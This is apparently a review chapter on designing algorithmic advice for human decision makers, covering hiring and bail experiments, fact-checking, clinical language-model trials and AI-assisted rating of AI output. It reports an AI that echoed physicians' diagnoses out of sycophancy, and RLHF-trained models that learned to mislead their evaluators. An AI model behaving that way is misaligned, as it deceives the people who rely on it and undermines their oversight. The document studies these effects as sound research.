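In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a recommendation becomes the final decision if the algorithm gives one and the person would comply with it in that case. Otherwise, the person decides as they would have without advice. The model rules out people who do the opposite of what the algorithm recommends. A recommendation therefore changes the decision only if the person would comply with it and would otherwise have decided differently. Its value is the average gain from those changed decisions, regardless of how good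 the recommendation would have been for everyone else.

Suppose a participant without advice hires all Engineering and Sales applicants and rejects all Communications applicants. The participant follows any advice except on Engineering applicants, who are certain to be good. The table shows how many of the five applicants of each type this participant would judge correctly.

| Type | Sales (2 applicants) | Communications (1 applicant) | No advice | Advice: hire | Advice: don't hire |
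|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bad | Bad | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B and C | Good | Bad | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| D | Good | Good | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| E | Bad | Good | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Three of the five type E applicants are good, so an algorithm making the decisions alone should hire all five. But two of the good applicants are engineers, whom the participant will hire anyway. The advice affects only the other three applicants, two of whom are bad, so "don't hire" is the better advice. The participant makes no mistakes on types B and C, so advice on them can only make the decisions worse.

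The experiment compared four rules for giving advice against giving none. The "predictive" rule recommends what the algorithm would do alone. The "complementary" rule ignores the engineers. The two "triage" rules are versions of these that give no advice on types B and C. The "expected" column is based on the behavior assumed in the table above.

| Rule | A | B and C | D | E | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy |
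|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | – | – | 76% | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Hire | 84% | 76.2% |
| Triage | Don't hire | – | Hire | Hire | 92% | 78.8% |
| Complementary | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Don't hire | 88% | 81.6% |
| Complementary triage | Don't hire | – | Hire | Don't hire | 96% | 80.1% |

People given the predictive rule merely matched the 76% that the algorithm could have achieved alone. People given any of the other three rules did significantly better than both the algorithm alone and people without advice, a result called complementarity.

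In theory, the best rule gives advice only where following it would correct a likely mistake. But the complementary rule, which gives advice on every applicant, scored highest in the experiment, though its lead over complementary triage could be due to chance. Participants fell six to eight points short of the expected accuracy when they always or never had advice, and 13 to 16 points short when they had it only sometimes.

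One likely reason is that people's own decisions were erratic, and withholding advice works badly if people often make mistakes alone. Without advice, they hired from each role at roughly the rate at which its applicants were good, instead of hiring everyone in a role where most were good. The algorithms that advised on only some cases may also have been harder to understand. Of the participants with an algorithm, 39% wrongly answered at least one question about how it worked, and the results were clearer among the rest.

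### Designing advice from past mistakes

McLaughlin and Spiess knew everything about their applicants, but they also derive a rule for a designer who knows only what people decided without advice and which decisions were right. The rule recommends hiring a type of applicant if enough of those whom people reject are good, and rejecting the type if enough of those whom people hire are bad. Otherwise, it gives no advice.

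When both kinds of mistake are equally costly, "enough" means a share of at least:

1 / (1 + κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the rate at which people comply with advice when they would otherwise be wrong, divided by the rate when they would otherwise be right. If the two rates are equal, κ is 1, and at least half of people's unaided decisions must be wrong for advice to be worth giving. If κ is 4, one fifth is enough, because people will ignore most of the advice that would mislead them.

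Participants without advice hired 67% of type E applicants. Of those they hired, 36% were bad, and of those they rejected, 53% were good. With κ at 1, the rule therefore recommends hiring type E. It recommends "don't hire", as the complementary rule does, only when κ is above roughly 4. So the best advice depends on κ, which can't be estimated from records of unaided decisions. Real employers have even less information because, like courts, they face the selective labels problem.

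Another approach is to test several rules on randomly chosen cases and keep whichever advice works best for each type. In this experiment, that approach selects the triage rule, but participants who had that rule scored 2.8 points lower than those with the complementary rule. Apart from chance, this shouldn't happen if people respond to each piece of advice in the same way whatever the rest of the rule, so their responses probably do depend on the rest of the rule. For example, participants under the triage rule could infer from a missing recommendation that the applicant was type B or C, while people who never had advice could not.

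### Learning when to advise

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tests a program that uses a person's own first answer to decide whether advice would help. In the experiment, 1,096 online workers each judged 50 defendants, estimating how likely each one was to violate the terms of pretrial release. After each estimate, the program either showed the worker a risk algorithm's estimate, which they could use to revise their own, or moved on. Noti and Chen had trained the program on 6,250 earlier unaided estimates to predict when the algorithm would be closer to the truth than the person. The program gave advice in 37% of cases, and its choice of whether to advise was right 74% of the time.

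The score in the table is one minus the squared error, so higher is better. The last column shows a measure closely related to the weight of advice.

| When workers saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Influence of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| In about a third of cases, at random | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| When the program chose to show it | 0.781 | 0.81 |
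| Whenever it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 0.79 |

The result in the last row required knowing the outcomes in advance, so it shows only what perfectly timed advice could achieve. The program beat constant advice by about 0.01, but the algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

Workers with the program beat the algorithm on a second score, one minus the absolute error, and Noti and Chen conclude from this that the workers performed about as well as the algorithm. That score is a poor test because it rewards extreme answers. About 33% of the defendants violated their terms, so a worker who answered 0% every time would have scored about 0.67, higher than any group in the experiment. Even on the first score, answering 30% for everyone would have scored about 0.78, the same as workers with the program.

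People responded much more to advice that came rarely, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. Among workers who received advice at random, those who happened to get it less often moved further toward it (a correlation of −0.29). Chance determined how often each of them saw it, so differences between the workers probably don't explain this. As a group, they were more than twice as responsive as workers who always saw the advice, but this larger gap could have other causes. Greater influence also didn't guarantee better decisions, as the group that received advice at random scored lower than the group that always had it.

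Rare advice may also keep people from imitating the algorithm and losing the strengths they could add to it. The algorithm never predicted a risk of 0%. Workers without advice predicted 0% in 10.5% of cases, and were more accurate than usual when they did. Workers who always saw the algorithm's estimate almost stopped predicting 0%, while those with the program still did so 11% of the time.

People could instead decide for themselves when to see the advice. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) compared this with letting a trained program decide, under a limit on how often people could have extra information. In its two user studies, the program could improve on people's own choices about when to see the information, but how much better it did depended on the task. One possible reason is that people follow information less when they haven't asked for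 it.

### Automate, show or withhold

Noti and Chen's program needs the person to answer every case first. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky propose a method that needs only a record of how accurate people are when they see an AI's probability. They use this record to estimate V(x), the share of cases people classify correctly when the AI puts the probability of "true" at x. They call V a sufficient statistic because, under their main assumption, a designer who knows it doesn't need to know anything else about people's biases, effort or private information.

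The method has three steps:

1. Show people the AI's probability in every case and measure their accuracy at each level, which gives V(x).
2. Compare V(x) with the accuracy of the AI alone, which is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Automate the cases where the AI is more accurate.
3. Use the shape of V to decide how much to tell people about the remaining cases.

Let V(p) be people's accuracy when the AI shows them a probability of p, and suppose the AI's predictions are 40% and 60% equally often. If people see the exact figures, their accuracy is the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6). If they see "50%" both times, it is V(0.5). Showing the exact figures is better if V is convex, while showing 50% is better if V is concave. V can be concave if people stop making an effort once they see a confident prediction.

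Agarwal and colleagues tried this on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They could search the web and saw how likely GPT-4o, then a leading model, thought each statement was to be true. People and the AI were almost equally accurate overall, at 73.5% and 73.3%, but they differed in which statements they got right.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of people who see the probability |
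|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People were more accurate than the AI only when the AI's probability was between 33% and 69%. Since V was roughly bowl-shaped, the predicted best policy was to automate all cases outside that range and show people the exact probability for cases inside it. In September 2024, the researchers tested this and four other policies on 2,000 new participants.

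| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see a three-level signal | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Automate confident cases, withhold the AI's probability on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Automate confident cases, show the exact probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |

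The best policy was 2.6 points more accurate than giving people advice on every case, and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. Nearly all of this gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases where it was unsure, and so had little information to give, added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

When a person has to make every decision, advice is much more valuable and adds 3.5 points. A three-level signal worked as well as the exact probability.

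V describes people, not the AI, so the researchers could also estimate what would happen with a better model. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search. Alone, it was right on 86.4% of a sample of statements. People who saw its probability for every statement would score an estimated 83.0%, and the best policy would score 86.7%. That policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but this would raise overall accuracy by less than half a point over the AI alone. With GPT-4o, the best policy would give people 45.5% of the statements, for a gain of 2.3 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than measured, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

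### When the same probability means different things

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Amin and colleagues, responding to the 2025 version, object that this assumption typically fails when people and the AI share evidence, which is the situation their model of overlap describes.

Agarwal and colleagues accept the point and give an extreme example. Suppose a person and an AI always have the same evidence. If the person sees "50%" because the AI is unsure, the person is unsure too and is right half the time. But if "50%" is an average of cases where the AI is certain of "true" and cases where it is certain of "false", the person is also certain and is always right. V(0.5) would have to be 50% in the first situation and 100% in the second.

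Even so, no prediction was off by more than 1.6 points, and the policies ranked in nearly the predicted order. The largest error was for people without the AI. They did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for them.

But fact-checking was a favourable test, because the correlation between people's unaided judgments and the AI's was only 0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones. Radiologists who read the same X-ray as an AI probably share far more evidence with it. A hospital could still use the method to find a promising policy, but it would need to test that policy on its own radiologists before relying on the prediction.

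### When people follow only part of a plan

Compliance matters even more when one decision affects the next. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows that following an excellent plan most of the time can be worse than never following it.

In a simplified version of their example, a doctor chooses a treatment and then a follow-up drug. The usual treatment leads to a result worth 1. A new treatment leads to a result worth 1.1 if the doctor then prescribes a new drug, but −0.9 if the doctor prescribes the usual one. The best plan is the new treatment followed by the new drug. Suppose the doctor follows each recommendation with probability θ (theta) and otherwise acts from habit.

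| What the doctor does | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the usual treatment | 1 − θ | 1 |
| Chooses the new treatment, then the usual drug | θ(1 − θ) | −0.9 |
| Chooses the new treatment, then the new drug | θ² | 1.1 |

If θ is the probability that the doctor complies, the average result is 1 − 1.9θ + 2θ². A doctor who always complies gets 1.1, but one who complies 90% of the time gets 0.91, which is worse than the 1 from ignoring the algorithm. At 50%, the result is 0.55. The plan beats the doctor's usual treatment only if θ is above 0.95. Below that, the algorithm should recommend the usual treatment, even though the new one is the better decision for anyone who will complete the plan.

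Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that at any level of compliance below 100%, the loss can be arbitrarily large in some problems. They also give an efficient way to calculate the best advice for a known level of compliance, and this advice never does worse than people's existing habits. Low compliance is realistic, as they illustrate with the car-parts experiment, where merchants rejected 71% of the tool's recommendations and their overrides reduced profits.

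The doctor in this example complies at random. A real doctor who knew the two steps belonged together might accept both or neither, so presenting them as a package could solve the problem without giving up the better treatment.

Adjusting advice to how people are likely to respond has worked in at least one business. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study by Sun and co-authors in Alibaba's warehouses, where software recommends a box size for each order. Sun's team changed the recommendations for orders on which workers were more than 50% likely to override the software. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

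### What people infer from missing advice

People who get no advice on a case may decide it differently than they would have without an AI, though designers often assume they won't. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians by withholding some of an AI's predictions and telling them so. This reduced the negative effects of automation bias overall but increased false negatives, cases where clinicians missed something that was there. The increase came from how they reacted to the missing predictions, not from the accuracy of the method for choosing which to withhold. Some of them may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

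The harm appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI before. Those who had used it may have learned from experience what a missing prediction means, though the two groups could also have differed in other ways.

This is a problem for McLaughlin and Spiess's rule for learning from past mistakes. Its guarantee assumes that when people get no advice, or ignore it, their decisions are on average at least as good as before the algorithm was introduced. McLaughlin and Spiess expected the absence of advice to improve decisions, if anything, because it can convey useful information and encourage people to think harder. It may also help when people would be afraid to depart from a recommendation, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's earlier model of judges.

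Noti and Chen acknowledge that people could misuse selective advice to push users toward decisions that aren't in their interest. As a safeguard, they train the risk algorithm separately, for accuracy alone, so the program that chooses when to advise can withhold an estimate but can't distort it. The program could still mislead users through its choice of which estimates to show. It misjudged when to advise in about a quarter of cases, and a worker who never sees the withheld estimates can't notice such errors. Letting workers open those estimates on request would help, though it might reduce the benefit of withholding them.

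Agarwal and colleagues also consider exaggerating the AI's probability because people respond too weakly to it. They warn that the benefit may fade as people learn that the figures aren't accurate. Even if the benefit lasted, a doctor or judge would have good reason to object, because they're responsible for the decision and would be basing it on a false number.

The hiring game suggests that strategic advice can work even when people can see how it is produced. The complementary rule recommended rejecting type E applicants even though most of them were good, so the recommendation would be misleading if read as a judgment of those applicants. But participants could see the whole rule, and it still produced the best results. An employer could be even more open by labelling the recommendation as advice about Sales and Communications applicants only.

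A short notice may not make clear why advice is missing. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an experiment on personal finance, the instructions tell participants that the AI gives recommendations only when they would be highly valuable. In other cases, participants see "No advice available." They could take this to mean that the AI is unsure and they should be more careful, or that they are likely to choose well alone and need less care.

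## Physicians who consult a language model

A risk score or an image classifier gives everyone the same advice about the same case. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its advice in ordinary sentences, and the advice depends on what the physician types. The physician can ask for an explanation, mention a test result the model didn't have, or object to a diagnosis and get a different answer.

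A physician can follow such advice in part, since an answer might list five possible diagnoses, with the evidence for each, and suggest seven next steps. In most of the trials, experts therefore award points to the physician's final answer. The break-even condition still works with points instead of cases. To beat the model, a physician's changes to its answer must add more points than they remove.

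### Better than before, but not better than the model

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases based on real patients. A randomly chosen group could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, and the true effect could plausibly range from four points worse to eight points better. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

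The physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck with their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial didn't test any of these explanations. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

Later trials found clearer gains. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about managing five patients' care, and those with GPT-4 scored about six points higher than those without it. They also took longer and didn't clearly beat GPT-4 alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

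*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a much larger effect. The 58 physicians who completed this trial in Pakistan had all taken a course on using language models. Those who could consult one scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who couldn't. Because everyone took the course, the trial can't show how much the training contributed, although the paper concludes that AI education is critical. These physicians also scored far lower without AI than the Americans in the first trial, which left more room for improvement. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

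### Who answers first

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a tool built for collaboration would do better than an ordinary chatbot. The study used a customised GPT-4, 70 American physicians, and the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues. In the AI-first group, physicians pasted in the case and could read the AI's analysis before answering. In the physician-first group, they answered alone, then pasted in the case and their answers. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently, then list where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and criticise both sets of reasoning.

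| Trial | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Trained physicians in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first | 75% | 82% | 87% |

Both groups improved on the 75% baseline, which comes from the physician-first group's initial answers. A second look at the case could therefore explain some of that group's gain. The three-point difference between the two groups could be due to chance, as could the gap between either group and the AI alone.

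The order did seem to matter for the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the answer that would most directly affect a patient. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on this part. In the physician-first group, consulting the AI raised this part of the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The physicians gained 102 points in total and lost 13, so the advice helped far more than it hurt.

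Everett and colleagues also found that the AI copied the physicians. They compared its supposedly independent analyses with the physicians' first answers in a sample of 58 cases. The AI's list included all three of a physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it hadn't seen those answers and in 48% when it had, despite instructions to analyse the case before considering them. The researchers link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

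A physician who gives the AI their own diagnosis and then finds it in the AI's list may take this as confirmation. This is an extreme form of correlation neglect, because the evidence the two opinions share includes the physician's own answer. A designer could avoid much of the problem by having the AI analyse the case before it receives that answer.

A physician's input can make the AI's advice worse, but a good physician can also point it in the right direction. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) studies both effects, using published case records and data from the trial by Everett and colleagues. It argues that researchers can't judge a model's safety by testing it on its own, because a clinician's reasoning can change its later advice.

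Physicians often fail to correct their mistakes even when they answer first and the AI then disagrees. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists who had started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it in 35–47% of cases after seeing the AI's suggestions. In some of the remaining cases, the AI was presumably wrong too.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that listened to simulated visits and made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information. Suggestions at that stage can affect which questions physicians ask as well as what they conclude from the answers. The study found a sign of over-reliance.

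### Trials that planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested whether physicians would catch a language model's mistakes. The trial added errors to the model's recommendations because its six cases might otherwise contain too few to test this. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on the cases if they wished. Half of the physicians saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw versions with errors added in three cases.

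The planted errors lowered the average score from 84.9% to 73.3%, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the altered advice.

Those averages include the three unaltered cases. If the physicians did as well on those three as the other group did, they were right in only about 55–60% of the cases with planted errors. That's a large drop, but it still means they rejected the bad advice and found the right diagnosis more often than not. If every planted error made the AI's main diagnosis wrong, the altered AI alone could have scored at most 50%, much lower than the physicians who used it.

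The paper attributes the drop to automation bias, but the design can't show this. No group worked without AI, and even a physician who weighed the advice perfectly would do worse when the advice got worse. To show over-reliance, the study would need to compare these physicians with unaided ones on the same cases.

A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to help physicians find the errors. In it, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of six cases. Some also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9) than the physicians who saw only the advice.

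The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the case-by-case ratings, but the ratings seem more likely to have helped because they show which recommendations to doubt. Planted errors also make the test easier, because other models may easily spot a mistake that a researcher inserted but share the mistakes that a model makes on its own.

### An AI that checks real visits

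Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model tool called AI Consult to review clinicians' work during real visits. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first version of the tool, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

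The second version runs in the background. Each time a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, GPT-4o reviews it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal but must open and acknowledge a red one before continuing. They can then change their decision or keep it.

Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Advice can therefore come too late to be useful even if nobody has acted on the decision yet.

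Good advice on its own also had little effect on what clinicians did. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, including visits with clinicians who had no access to the tool, for whom it ran silently. In the first month, this share was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts. It fell substantially after Penda offered coaching, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as "peer champions" and told clinicians how they ranked against others.

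Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Independent physicians, who didn't know which group a visit came from, reviewed a sample of the records. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of whether they felt better didn't differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

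A trial published in Nature Medicine in 2026 used patients' health as its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers conclude that the tool was safe and that any benefit is probably modest.

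As in the earlier study, the records were better, with experts more likely to approve of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the thoroughness of the notes. But a tool that flags missing details in notes can improve the notes more than the care. Prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs showed no clear change. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so the tool had few failures to prevent. Even a small benefit could be worthwhile, though, because the tool cost four cents per patient and did not lengthen the typical visit.

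Experts rated the advice in 918 of 1,000 red alerts from the trial as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Even if they rejected all 82 of the less satisfactory recommendations, 150 of the 232 rejections, or 65%, were of advice that the experts considered good. Overrides improve on the AI only if more than half of them are of wrong advice.

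The experts judged 716 of the 1,000 responses to be unjustified. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases and followed it fully in 195, so at least 289 of the responses that followed it partially, or about half, must have been unjustified. Clinicians can apparently accept part of the advice and still leave out something important.

The experts hadn't treated these patients, however, and a clinician may have known that a patient couldn't pay for a test or had already tried the recommended drug. The University of Birmingham also notes, in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, that researchers still need to test whether the results apply in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

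### What current systems can do alone

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI roles discuss a patient. The system starts with a short description, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that its accuracy was 83.2% on 304 complex published cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On 325 emergency department cases, accuracy was 80.3% for MAI-DxO and 46.8% for physicians.

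Much of this ability comes from the underlying models. GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, solved 78.9% of the complex cases, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without Microsoft's system.

The study didn't test physicians who could see the AI's answer, but the break-even condition shows what they would have to do to improve on that answer. The table assumes they are as likely to be right on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the others. This probably overstates their accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong, since those may be harder for everyone. The table also assumes physicians never replace a right answer with a wrong one.

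| | Complex cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| Physicians alone | 36.1% | 46.8% |
| Override ratio needed | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Best possible joint accuracy | 89.3% | 89.5% |
| Most right advice they can override and still match the AI | 7% | 11% |
| How often they must accept right advice when their own answer is wrong | 89% | 78% |

On the complex cases, physicians could add at most six points to the AI's score. To avoid losing more points than they add, they would have to accept the AI's correct answer at least 89% of the time when their own was wrong. If they accepted it only half the time, the pair would score about 63%, compared with 36% for physicians alone, but still 20 points below the AI alone.

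The comparison left out specialists, who would normally treat patients like those in the complex cases and would presumably do better. The emergency cases aren't typical either. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) points out that they cover only people who were admitted to hospital and had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. When the AI or a physician asked for information missing from the file, the simulation could make up an answer.

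### What the physician learns at the bedside

In a simulated case, the physician and the AI can learn only what is in the same file, so the physician has no private information. Overriding the AI can improve the decision only if the physician reasons better about those facts, and on these tests the AI usually reasons better.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a real visit in which Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh that could mean a heart defect. She said she would have missed the problem "on any other day" and credited AI Consult with helping her. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. AI Consult reviews typed notes, so it depended on someone to examine the child and record what they heard.

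A physician can give a language model private information, such as what they heard through the stethoscope, and ask again, whereas a judge can't tell a points system that a defendant has just found a job. If the new recommendation matches the physician's judgment, no override is needed. If the recommendation stays the same, the physician has more reason to follow it than before. An override is then most justified when the physician's information is hard to put into words, such as how ill a patient looks, or when there is no time to write it down.

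Tests on simulated cases therefore understate what physicians contribute in practice, but they can't show by how much. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) comes a little closer to practice by using randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency room. A language model outperformed physicians when both gave second opinions at three stages, from triage to admission. Because the physicians weren't treating the patients, the comparison may still leave out much of what a treating physician would notice. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will interact with its system directly.

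### Trust and skill change with use

Most of the trials with written cases last about an hour for each physician, and the tool is often unfamiliar. After a year of daily use, a physician might have learned when the tool is unreliable, become tired of its alerts or stopped checking its answers. They might also have become better or worse at working without it.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose measuring four effects separately. Suppose that, after six months, physicians are right in 70% of cases if they have never had a tool, 80% if they are getting it for the first time, 76% if they have had it throughout, and 66% if they have just lost it.

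| Effect | Comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation | Use throughout against first use | 76 − 80 = −4 |
| Global | Use throughout against no use | 76 − 70 = +6 |
| Skilling | Tool just removed against no use | 66 − 70 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A one-session trial would find the gain of ten points, but a hospital that adopted the tool would gain only six after half a year. A tool can also make decisions worse at first but become useful with practice, in which case the hospital should let people train on it before they use it with patients. The negative skilling effect would matter whenever the tool broke down.

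To measure all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial, in which people are randomly assigned to four groups. One group has the tool throughout, one never has it, one starts using it at staggered times, and one starts with it and loses it at staggered times. In any month, researchers can then compare new users, long-term users, former users and people who have never used it.

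Many trials instead randomise by case whether the advice is shown. This is efficient if each decision is independent of earlier ones, but not if seeing the advice changes how people make later decisions. Suppose physicians check the AI less and less as they see more of its advice. In a trial that shows it in half the cases, they build up this habit more slowly than in a hospital that always shows it, so the trial underestimates the harm. The Wisconsin bail experiment also randomised by case. Its researchers tested for effects of earlier cases on later ones and found none, but acknowledged the test might have been too weak to detect them.

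The double wedge needs more participants, because people who start or stop partway through can't contribute to every comparison. It also assumes that the algorithm stays the same during the trial and recommends a single decision. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that language models usually do neither, but argue that the same ideas apply.

If physicians lost diagnostic skill, they would perform worse with the AI as well as without it, because they use that skill to correct its mistakes. They would catch fewer errors and, when they did catch one, find the right answer less often. Wang and Baiocchi cite Budzyń and co-authors (2025) on the loss of skill, but describe the evidence that AI causes it as still early.

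At Penda, the opposite may have happened. During the 2025 study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians had learned to avoid the problems in advance. They may have become better at medicine, or only better at writing notes that don't trigger alerts. Penda also adjusted the alerts during the first month, which could account for some of the fall. To find out whether the skill lasts, Penda could hide the alerts from a random group of experienced users for a few weeks while the tool keeps running in the background, and have physicians review the quality of care those users provide.

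## People who check AI output with AI help

AI developers use follow-or-adjust designs on their own products. A person rates a language model's answer with help from a second AI, which points out possible mistakes or proposes a rating. Developers use these ratings to train and evaluate the model, so a rater's mistake can affect many later answers.

### Why raters need help

A program can check some answers, such as the solution to an equation, but it can't check whether an answer is helpful or honest. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to give answers that the separate model scores highly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, points out that rating an answer is usually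 easier and cheaper than writing a good one.

Rating AI output gets harder as models improve. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues argued in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that typical people already could not judge model output consistently without help. RLHF can make this worse, because it rewards whatever raters approve of, including convincing mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), RLHF raised evaluators' error rate from 42.9% to 58.5% on a question-answering task and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming, without making the model better at either.

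People may not notice when they miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants checked the work of AI coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others.

Google DeepMind uses the term amplified oversight for methods that use AI to improve human judgments of AI. The goal is for people to rate an answer as well as they would if they understood all of the AI's reasons for it and could reflect on it indefinitely. For example, lawyers would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but an AI could pick out a few suspicious lines for them to judge quickly.

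McAleese and colleagues tested this idea at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code. It caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than experienced contractors, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote reviews about as thorough as the model's own, with fewer invented bugs. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so they improved its reviews mainly by removing false alarms.

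### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied fact-checking at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether a sentence written by a chatbot was accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. They treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the correct answer.

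Their AI rater, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, worked in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence on each claim.
3. Select relevant quotes, copied word for word.
4. Explain whether the quotes support each claim.
5. Give a verdict on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as a measure of the AI's confidence, and it was a fairly good guide to how often the AI was right.

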